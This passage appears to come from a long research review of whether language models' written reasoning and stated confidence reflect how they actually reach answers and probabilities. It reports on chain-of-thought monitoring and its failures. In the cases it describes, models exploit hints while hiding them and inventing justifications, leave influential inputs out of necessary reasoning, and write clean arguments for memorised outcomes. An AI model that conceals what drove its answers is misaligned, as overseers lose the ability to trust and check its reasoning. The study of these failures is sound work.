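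The pattern was different on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. There the probe and the forced answers started near chance and improved gradually, at about the same rate as the monitor. The researchers measured this by comparing how steeply the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero means that the text and the model's internal state progressed together.

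| Model | Recall questions (MMLU-Redux) | Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the hard questions therefore looks almost entirely real by this measure. GPT-OSS 120B's gap on the hard questions was still about half its gap on the easy ones, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee real reasoning.

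A probe may detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. The forced answers help address this because they come from the model itself, and they gave similar results. In a practical check, the researchers also stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident. The model kept 97% of its accuracy on the recall questions while generating 68% less text.

The model sometimes did real reasoning on easy questions too. On a question about Python programming, the probe's leading answer was at first the one that would be right for an older version, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At the 38th step, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The model backtracked or reconsidered about 4.5 times per 100 steps in ordinary responses, but only 2 times per 100 in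 responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. A change of mind in the text is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order in which the text and the internal state changed.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence in a model's reasoning at which it settles on its answer. They tested three open models on four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, and kept only problems that the model could not solve without reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the probability it gave that answer.

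The models' confidence usually jumped instead of climbing steadily. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. The researchers call the sentence that causes this jump the commitment boundary. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After that point, the models often wrote that they should double-check or consider alternatives, but their forced answers barely changed.

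The researchers also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems, adding or subtracting up to 5. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

This is good evidence that the earlier steps matter more, but it somewhat overstates the contrast. When the researchers altered the numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to correct the errors. The later steps can evidently still affect the answer, since corrupting half of their numbers changed it in 28% of runs, even if they rarely change it when nobody tampers with them. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling these later steps useless, since they may help the model adjust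 its confidence or handle follow-up questions.

Boppana and colleagues found that performative reasoning depended on how hard the question was, while Scalena and colleagues found that it depended more on the model. This may be partly because Scalena and colleagues had already removed the easy problems, where most of the performative reasoning occurred in the other study.

Both studies used questions with a definite answer, and a model often reaches such an answer suddenly. A probability, however, can be slightly too high or too low, so a model might settle on "unlikely" early in its working and on 1.5% only later. Other researchers have run similar tests on forecasts.

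### Reasoning that a model can't do without

A model that can answer without reasoning can also leave things out of its reasoning without affecting its answer. Anthropic tested for this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it.

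Anthropic also trained models in an environment that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their written reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. It often gave a made-up argument for the wrong answer instead. However, Anthropic noted that these questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning, and that a model might be unable to leave out its real reasons on harder ones.

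Scott Emmons and colleagues developed this possibility into a general proposal in 2025. They argued that in earlier experiments where a model's reasoning concealed an influence on its answer, the model could have answered without writing any reasoning, so the reasoning could be a rationalization. If a problem is too hard for that, they argued, the model has to work through the necessary steps in writing, where a reader can see them. In their own experiments on such problems, the reasoning almost always revealed what the researchers were looking for.

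In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds more generally. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. In one task, it chose among ten thyroid diagnoses based on a patient record of 22 items, including age, sex, medications and hormone levels. The researchers counted reasoning as necessary for a case only if the model, when forced to answer immediately, gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1%.

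To find out whether an item mattered, the researchers deleted it from the record and compared about a thousand runs with it to a thousand without. They needed this many because a model's answers vary from run to run, so a difference between two single runs could be chance.

Suppose the model gets a patient's diagnosis right in 80 of 100 runs when the record gives the patient's sex, and in 60 of 100 runs when it doesn't. If including the sex doesn't make the model more likely to reach the diagnosis without using it, then at most 60 of the 80 correct answers were reached without it. The patient's sex must have influenced at least the other 20, which is 25% of the correct answers.

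In general, let p₁₁ be the share of correct answers when the item is present and p₀₁ the share when it is absent, with the model writing out its reasoning both times. If *s* is the share of runs in which the item is present and the model reaches the correct answer without its influence, then the share that the item did influence is p₁₁ − *s*. Bürger and colleagues assume that *s* is no greater than p₀₁, so this share is at least p₁₁ − p₀₁. Dividing by all the correct answers gives the lower bound:

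R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

In the example, R = (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.25. When the item doesn't raise the share of correct answers, the researchers set R to zero. Epidemiologists call the same quantity the excess fraction and use it to estimate how many cases of a disease would not have occurred without some exposure.

The true share can be much higher than R. In the example, the model might have relied on the patient's sex in all 80 correct runs, even though it could have reached 60 of those answers another way. We also can't tell from R which 20 answers depended on the patient's sex. R is only a minimum for how often honest reasoning should mention the patient's sex. If the model cited it as a reason in 2 of the 80 correct runs, the rate would be 2.5%, a tenth of the minimum.

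The actual results were worse. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an item recording whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its writing. Another model judged whether the written reasoning used each item or only repeated it from the record, and its labels matched the researchers' about 95% of the time. In a second medical task, with 48 possible diagnoses, the written reasoning also mostly left out the patient's age and sex.

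The 19% is an average over patients for whom including the item raised the share of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points. The researchers selected these cases because the item mattered, so the figure doesn't mean that sex influenced a fifth of all the model's diagnoses. They needed the threshold to get reliable estimates and to exclude items that only decided close calls. The influence wasn't improper, since a doctor might reasonably consider a patient's sex too. The result is important because the model needed to reason in writing, and the writing still left out something that had affected the answer.

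One defense of the proposal is that the model may have interpreted the hormone levels in its written reasoning and taken the patient's sex into account only at the end, in a single step it didn't need to write out. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had produced without knowing the patient's sex and found the point where its answer had settled. They then added the sex to the record while keeping the model's internal state for the reasoning frozen, and forced an answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the full effect of sex and about 14% of the effect of the thyroxine item, so most of the influence passed through the reasoning. The experiment covered only 13 or 14 patients per item, all with the same diagnosis.

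The researchers don't know how an item can shape the reasoning without appearing in it. The model might apply different normal ranges for hormone levels to men and women without writing this down. The item might also slightly favor one diagnosis at many points in the reasoning, or the model might reason about it internally while writing about something else. Taking a patient's sex into account doesn't require many consecutive steps of reasoning. The researchers suspect that the proposal holds for considerations that do, as those in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues probably did.

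Omission and rationalization are therefore different failures. In an omission, the reasoning can lead to the answer and still leave out something that influenced it. In the hospital estimate, the model might put the chance of a failed generator at 0.10 partly because the prompt mentions that the hospital is in a poor district. If it then chose the other factors separately and multiplied them all, the calculation would have produced the 1.5%, so it would not be a rationalization. But a reader would not know that the district had affected the result. The two failures can also occur together, as when Anthropic's models followed a hint, did not mention it and justified the answer on other grounds.

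Bürger and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that necessary reasoning cannot be a rationalization. Their test shows that the model didn't have the answer before it began to write. But Scalena and colleagues found that a model may need the first quarter of its reasoning to reach an answer and then use the rest to justify it.

### How a model can learn to skip its own steps

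Nobody needs to train a model to ignore its working for this to happen. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced the behavior in very small models that learned only to predict the next symbol in lines of arithmetic. Each line had a problem, one step of working and an answer, such as:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 rather than −1 because the arithmetic wraps around at 97, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. A model can get this answer by reading the working and calculating 18 − 19, or by skipping the working and calculating 2 × 9 − 19 directly from the problem. If every line is correct, both methods give the right answer, so a reader can't tell which one the model used.

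The researchers then put errors into the training data. In some lines, they replaced the first number in the working with a random one but left the answer correct, for example:

2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96

A model that relies on the working would predict 31 here and be wrong. In other lines, the error is in the problem instead. Suppose 10% of lines have an error in the working and 1% have one in the problem. A model that relies on the working will be wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 1% for a model that uses the problem directly. Training favors whatever predicts the next symbol best, so it pushes the model toward skipping the working.

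The researchers tested which method a model had learned by replacing the number in its working with a random one and checking whether the answer changed. When the working in the training data contained few errors, the answer changed accordingly. Once the error rate passed a threshold, the models still wrote out a step of working, but replacing its number increasingly left the answer unchanged.

Models didn't start skipping the working as soon as doing so became slightly more accurate. Wang and colleagues think this is because training favors simple rules, and finishing 18 − 19 takes one operation while solving the whole problem takes two. They tested this with longer problems, where skipping the working meant doing three operations at once, and found that it took more errors before the models began to skip. This fits the finding that models rely more on their working for hard questions, where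 answering directly is difficult or impossible.

The models' reliance on their working also changed during training. With errors in 10% of the working and 1% of the problems, a model first learned to follow the working. Then, for a time, it became very uncertain whenever the working and the problem disagreed, which suggests that it was comparing the two. Finally, it learned to answer from the problem alone. Longer training therefore made the working less faithful while the model's predictions kept improving. The models also relied less on their working when a problem allowed a shortcut, such as ending in "× 0", which makes the answer 0 whatever the earlier steps are.

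These models had only three layers and processed lines of 11 symbols, and the researchers did not use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that companies use to build reasoning models. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce working that a model doesn't use, but it doesn't show that large models came to do this in the same way. Still, the conditions are not unusual. People often publish a sound answer next to working that contains a slip, and they publish estimates that did not come from the reasons listed beside them, as NASA's managers did. A model trained on such text could predict the number better by relying less on the working.

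## When and how does a model form the probability it states?

Models often settle on a multiple-choice answer well before their written reasoning ends. Researchers have also looked for the point at which a model forms the probability it states, both when it rates its confidence in a factual answer and when it forecasts an event.

### Confidence in a factual answer

Suppose a model answers a trivia question and the user then asks how sure it is. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, compared two accounts of how the model arrives at the confidence it states. In one, the model works out its confidence only when the user asks, by going back over the question and the answer. In the other, it computes confidence as part of answering, stores it in its activations and retrieves it when asked.

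They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, or numerical settings, made by their employer, Google. Each prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its choice.

A model's activations at each token can depend only on the text up to that point. At the line break, the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If the activations there control the rating, the model must have computed something about its confidence before it processed the request.

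The researchers first tried to raise and lower the model's stated confidence. They averaged the activations from 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average from 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflected confidence rather than correctness. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. This worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, it worked best in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the model stores confidence at the line break and retrieves it at the colon. The same change had no effect at the token right after the line break.

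Next the researchers replaced the answer with an average of other answers, so that the model could no longer evaluate what it had written. Its confidence in answers it had rated highly fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original layer 25 activations at the line break alone recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them one token later recovered none.

To check whether the line break stored confidence in the answer or just the answer's content, the researchers moved line-break activations from one question to another. When a highly rated answer received activations from a poorly rated one, its rating fell, even though the question and answer being rated hadn't changed. Swapping in the other direction raised the rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings caused no such shift.

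Finally, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism through which a model uses information from earlier tokens. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking direct attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the rating.

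This is strong evidence that the model stores some of its confidence before anyone asks for it, but information from the answer also reaches the rating by routes other than the line break. In the longer prompt, blocking attention from every later token to the answer changed 70% of the ratings. When the researchers restored attention from the line break alone, 40% of the ratings still changed. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call storage the dominant process in the cases they studied, but not the only one.

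The model appears to store more than the token probabilities of its answer, which measure how readily it produced each word. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, where the model selects its first word, had no effect on stated confidence. The model therefore appears to evaluate the answer after producing it, which could in principle let it detect a mistake.

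This evaluation isn't especially accurate. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, Gemma's stated confidence was higher for the correct one about 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the average token probability. A stated confidence can reflect a real internal assessment and still predict correctness less well than a number that involves no assessment of the finished answer.

In the main experiments, Kumaran and colleagues also told the model to give no reasoning or explanation, to make the flow of information easier to trace. This excluded written reasoning, the part most at issue in a risk estimate. They repeated several of the tests on Magistral Small, Mistral's 24B reasoning model. Restoring and swapping the line-break activations changed its ratings too, but overwriting them with an average did not. Probes detected information about the eventual rating throughout the written reasoning,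 with the most at the end, so the model could probably read it from other places. Confidence may therefore build up as a reasoning model writes. However, Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left little variation to study.

### Why stated confidence is often too high

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence. They studied two 3B models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong but highly rated answers with the correct ones. In some cases the models' confidence dropped sharply, and the researchers traced which components were responsible.

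A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the effect. Cutting 3,000 of the connections between components, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones.

These components did not respond to whether an answer was true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", but he was a politician. The researchers tried four kinds of replacement across many such questions and measured how much each one reduced the preference for high ratings. Their scale was based on the scores that the model converts into token probabilities.

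| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered the model's confidence about as much as replacing it with nonsense. The drop seems to have occurred because the replacement was not the answer the model had chosen.

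Zhao and colleagues selected cases where the correct answer lowered the model's confidence, so these cases don't show that the models ignore truth altogether. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, and none of the ten most important components were the same. More likely, the models have some sensitivity to truth and a separate mechanism that favors high numbers.

Weakening that mechanism improved calibration. On one set of questions, Qwen's expected calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02. But when a model is far too confident, lowering all its ratings reduces this error even if the ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones any better. The improvement is good evidence that the researchers found a source of the inflation, but weaker evidence that the inflation was hiding an accurate estimate.

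Both groups also tested the 7B version of Qwen2.5. Kumaran and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.06, and Zhao and colleagues measured 0.65. The groups used different question sets, and Kumaran's group asked for a class such as "Likely" while Zhao's asked for a number. The answer format may account for part of the gap. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time on a numerical scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum percentages more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, although their activations contain better information.

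*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) offers an explanation for this. A probe can be thought of as a direction in a model's activations along which some quantity increases. In a 7B Qwen model, one probe tracked how often the model got a question right in 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80, and another tracked the confidence it stated. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so moving the activations along one barely moves them along the other. The model could therefore contain a good estimate of its own accuracy and still state a number that mostly reflects something else.

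Miao and Ungar then compared two ways of asking a model for its confidence. When the model rated its chances without solving the problem, the directions for confidence and accuracy partly agreed, with a similarity of up to 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, the two directions were largely opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. If this result extends to risk estimates, where people usually request the working and the number together, the working could make the number a worse report of the model's internal assessment. Miao and Ungar tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on questions with known answers.

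### Forecasts with and without reasoning

A model should have more to work out when it makes a forecast than when it answers a trivia question, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether it does. They used two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, trained by the company Eternis to forecast news events. One question was where a rapper charged with a terror offense would have his first court hearing (the answer was Westminster Magistrates' Court). Most prompts included summaries of up to five news articles. The model wrote its reasoning, a short answer and a probability that the answer was correct. According to the prompt, a version of the Brier score would determine the model's reward, so it had a reason to choose the probability carefully.

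To find out how much the reasoning contributed to the stated confidence, the researchers gave the 32B model an empty reasoning section and made it answer immediately. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning. They averaged the model's confidence on each question for each method, then compared the two sets of averages using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods put the questions in the same order.

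| Question set | Correlation between confidence with and without reasoning | Forced answer matched the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

The researchers found that the model stated nearly the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned, so the high rank correlation was not hiding a general rise or fall in confidence.

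Reasoning raised the accuracy of the model's forecasts by 1.9 percentage points on the main test set and by less on the other two. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time, and the model gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

The researchers also sorted the main questions by how widely the model spread its token probabilities over possible answers before reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the third of questions with the least spread, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the third with the most spread. In that last group, the model often lacked the relevant facts, which more reasoning could not supply. The researchers used such measurements to decide when the model should skip its reasoning, which cut the text it generated by 30% to 47% without a measurable loss of accuracy.

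Reasoning increased the token probability of the leading answer on about two-thirds of the main questions, but the model's stated confidence stayed about the same. This fits the finding that token probabilities explain little of stated confidence.

The confidence also remained similar even though the forced answer differed from the usual one on a third of the main questions. If the confidence came from the argument for a particular answer, it should often change when the answer changes. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that stated confidence mostly tracks how hard the question is. If so, the model might write "0.6" for a question of familiar difficulty and then argue for whichever answer it chose.

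The paper concludes that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins, but the experiment directly shows only that the model can reach nearly the same confidence without reasoning. An experienced engineer might glance at a hospital's generator and estimate a 2% risk of failure, then do a careful calculation and get 2% again. The calculation would have been unnecessary, but it could still have produced the second estimate. To rule out the possibility that the model's reasoning produces its forecast in the same way, the researchers would need to change the reasoning while keeping the question the same, and see whether the probability changed.

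### Removing and inventing evidence

The researchers also changed the evidence to test whether the written reasoning changed with the forecast. For 354 questions, they removed one news article at a time and ran the 8B model three times on each version. The average stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of the 1,303 resulting comparisons. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs of the same prompt.

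Suppose a model gives a politician a 60% chance of winning when it has an article about a new poll, and 50% when it doesn't. If it writes much the same argument both times, a reader couldn't tell from the argument that the article raised the estimate by ten percentage points.

The 23% is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and sequences of characters. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" barely affects such a measure, although it may reverse the argument. Second, the stated probabilities vary by chance. If they typically varied by 5 points between runs, two averages of three runs would differ by more than 5 points about 22% of the time, even with identical prompts. Some of the 107 cases may therefore reflect chance rather than the hidden influence of an article.

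A probe provides some evidence that the influence was real. It estimated from the model's activations whether the answer would be correct, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases its estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability. But the researchers normally applied their probes to the model's reasoning as well as the prompt, so a chance difference in what the model wrote could have moved both numbers.

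The forecasting model disclosed the influence of planted evidence much more often. The researchers added a misleading article, written by another model, Claude Sonnet, to 489 questions. The forecasting model followed the article and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and mentioned it without following it on another 14.7%. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%).

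These results are compatible. A fabricated article that points to a different answer is often the most striking item in the prompt, so the model is likely to discuss it. A real article may only add a little weight to a conclusion that the other four already support. Written reasoning may therefore show the main evidence for a forecast but often not explain why the probability is 60% rather than 50%. This is a serious weakness in a risk estimate, because people use the exact number.

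### Better numbers inside the model

Sarfati and colleagues also compared the model's stated confidence with a probe's estimates from its activations. The 8B model was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe.

However, the probe and the model's stated numbers were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, both ranked the right answer higher about 76% of the time. The probe's numbers were better calibrated, which is unsurprising because the researchers had trained it on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. Someone could get a similar improvement by learning to read this model's "93%" as about 70%. The result therefore doesn't show that the 8B model's activations held much information about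 its accuracy beyond what was in its stated numbers.

The case is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, which the researchers did not train for forecasting. Its probe ranked answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated confidence, and it kept this advantage when the researchers excluded responses in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model in the same family, the ranking advantage was no longer statistically clear after a similar check. For both models, the probe was much better calibrated than the stated confidence, with calibration errors of 0.102 against 0.255 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.054 against 0.287 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

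A probe trained on the 8B forecaster could rank answers almost as well using only the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. But the model may not use that information to produce the number it states. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's activations just before it answered weakly encoded its eventual confidence, but changing them did not change the rating.

### Reasoning around a known outcome

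A model can also base a forecast on something it was supposed to ignore. Researchers can score forecasts of past events at once, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training. One proposed solution is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

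The researchers divided the questions into 201 whose outcomes the models could have seen in training and 276 that resolved too late for that. Without any special instruction, the models' average Brier score was about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, where lower is better. The researchers then told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the models had complied fully, the earlier questions should have become about as hard as the later ones, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

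Human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on both groups of questions, 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions were not much harder. The researchers also compared two models on questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past many of these events, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The models had similar scores on questions that resolved after both models' training data ended, so the difference probably came from outcomes included in DeepSeek's training data.

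Asking the models to reason in writing did not solve the problem. After the instruction, more than 98% of their reasoning did not refer to anything after the cutoff date, according to an automated check that agreed with human reviewers 94% of the time. Yet the models still did better on the questions whose outcomes they could have seen, so their forecasts evidently drew on knowledge that their reasoning left out.

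One forecasting question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024. A model wrote that such ceasefires are rare and suggested 10% to 20% as a rough starting point. Its forecast was 4%, and there was no ceasefire. The argument from history is reasonable, but it doesn't obviously justify going as low as 4%. If the model remembered the outcome, that would explain the lower number.

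Other examples included explicit formulas. For a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, a model multiplied a 0.70 chance of a deal by a 0.60 chance that it would hold, which gives 0.42, while the reported forecast was 0.45. Another model assumed that a new country signs the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, about once a month. If signings occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. The reported forecast was 0.67. Li and colleagues averaged each forecast over three runs, so these differences don't show that the models ignored their formulas. The run that produced 0.42 may have reported exactly 0.42. The same caution applies to the 4% forecast for Russia and Ukraine.

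Models trained to reason had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 compared with 0.067, and their reasoning looked slightly cleaner. Li and colleagues suspect that training rewards these models both for visibly following instructions and for being right, which teaches them to write an acceptable argument for an outcome they have memorized. That is possible, but only three of the nine models were reasoning models, and those three may simply have memorized more.

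Changing activations directly may reduce models' use of later knowledge. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, found internal features associated with paying attention to dates, and strengthening them substantially reduced this use. Weakening or strengthening the features they had associated with using later knowledge had no effect, so they had not found the mechanism behind it.

### From confidence to a risk estimate

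Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models, and larger ones may depend more on their reasoning. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. A version that reasoned and searched the web did much worse at low reasoning effort than at medium or high effort. This doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since a model that thinks less may also search less effectively. The performance of a second version that had to break each question down in a fixed way dropped much less at low effort.

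In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models predicted which of two research ideas would work better. GPT-5 became more accurate as it reasoned for longer, though the gains shrank, and reasoning raised Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Llama 3.1, which its developers had not trained to reason at length, became slightly less accurate when the researchers asked it to think first.

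Size can't fully explain why reasoning changed the 32B forecaster's probabilities so little. *System1-Arena* (2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on questions from 13 fields. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 75.6% but worsened its Brier score, which measures the error in its probabilities, from 0.391 to 0.430. Reasoning must therefore have changed this model's probabilities considerably.

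When a model forms its answer also depends on the task. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), models of a similar size worked through tasks such as finding whether a count was odd or even. A probe could not identify the final answer until the counting was almost finished. A model can make a forecast from a few news summaries without working through steps like these.

Confidence in an answer also differs from the probability of an event. A model that puts the hospital's risk at 1.5% is 98.5% confident in the answer "no", and one that puts it at 0.1% is 99.9% confident. Both would fall into the "Almost certain" class of Gemma's ten, although one risk is 15 times the other. Experiments on confidence therefore provide little evidence about how a model chooses between two small risks, a choice that risk assessment often involves.

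A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who gave it, even though that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each of four options to multiple-choice questions. Only one option could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. Instead, they added up to between 135% and 243% when the prompt attributed the answers to the user, and to between 198% and 315% when it attributed them to the model. A model that estimates the chance of a power failure isn't rating an earlier answer in the same way, so its errors may follow a different pattern.

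Even if a model fixes its number early, the reasons it gives later may be the ones that led to that number. While processing the hospital prompt, it might combine the frequency of outages with the condition of the generators and arrive at something near 1.5%. If it then writes about outages and generators, it has named the considerations that mattered, even though the written multiplication came too late to produce the estimate. The article experiment suggests that this happens often but not reliably. In 353 of the 460 cases where removing an article changed the forecast, the reasoning changed as well.

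This also helps to reconcile the two main studies. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects real self-evaluation, while Sarfati and colleagues conclude that it distorts what the activations contain and barely depends on the reasoning. In the forced-answer test, the forecaster skipped its reasoning but still wrote an answer before stating a probability. It could therefore have evaluated that answer, as Gemma did, and stated a similar probability with or without the reasoning. The probability would then come from a real internal evaluation rather than from the written reasoning, though a mechanism like the one Zhao and colleagues found could still inflate it.

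## Do stated probabilities obey the rules they appeal to?

If a model calculates one probability from others, the numbers must be consistent, but they need not be if it estimates each one separately. Researchers can therefore learn something about where a number came from by checking it against the model's other numbers, without looking at the model's activations.

Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing the lower house and, if it does, a 50% chance of passing the upper house. The chance that it passes both must then be 60% × 50% = 30%. If the model instead gives a 45% chance of passing both, it did not get that number from the other two.

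The same check works when a model's output describes updating a probability on new evidence. Bayes' rule for such updates is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose the output gives a 2% chance that a bridge has a crack, and then a sensor gives a warning that is five times as likely with a crack as without one. The odds start at 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, and the warning multiplies them by five to give 0.102. This converts to a probability of 0.102/1.102, or about 9.3%. If the output gives 15% instead, that figure did not come from the update described. To reach 15%, either the warning would have to be 8.6 times as likely with a crack, or the starting probability would have to be 3.4%.

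We can't tell from a mismatch like this where the 15% came from. The model may have chosen it in advance, made an arithmetic error or used a consideration it didn't state. A match is even weaker evidence of where a number came from, because the model could have picked the factor of five to get 9.3%.

### Testing updates

*BASIL* (2025) uses this check to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user. It asks a model for four probabilities: the chance of an outcome before and after the evidence, and the chance of seeing the evidence if the outcome is true and if it is false. Any three of these determine the fourth, so the method can compare the model's stated update with the one calculated from its other answers. The method does not assume that the probabilities correspond to anything inside the model.

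Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared models from five families that had been pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained further. Larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule.

Models can do the arithmetic well when given the inputs. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used problems such as finding the chance that someone who tests positive has a condition, when the condition affects 1% of people and the test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. The answer is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. When models wrote out a short calculation, their errors nearly disappeared. In a risk estimate, however, the model usually has to supply such inputs itself.

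*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) separates judgment from arithmetic. In one version of its forecasting system, the model reads new evidence and writes an updated probability. In another, the model only judges how well the evidence fits each outcome, and the system then applies Bayes' rule. The system hides the current probability from the model while it makes these judgments, which makes it harder for the model to choose them to reach a particular updated probability.

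### Numbers pulled toward the middle

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events. One pair was rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. Separate questions covered each event, both together, either one, and each without the other. Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent, such as:

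P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) = 0

The first sum adds two probabilities and subtracts two, while the second adds two and subtracts one. The models' totals were close to zero for balanced sums like the first, but above zero for sums that added more probabilities than they subtracted. Psychologists had already found this pattern in people.

Zhu and Griffiths explain it with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment in which people estimate a probability by imagining N cases and counting those in which the event happens. They then allow for the small sample by acting as if they had also seen β cases in which it happened and β in which it did not. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β).

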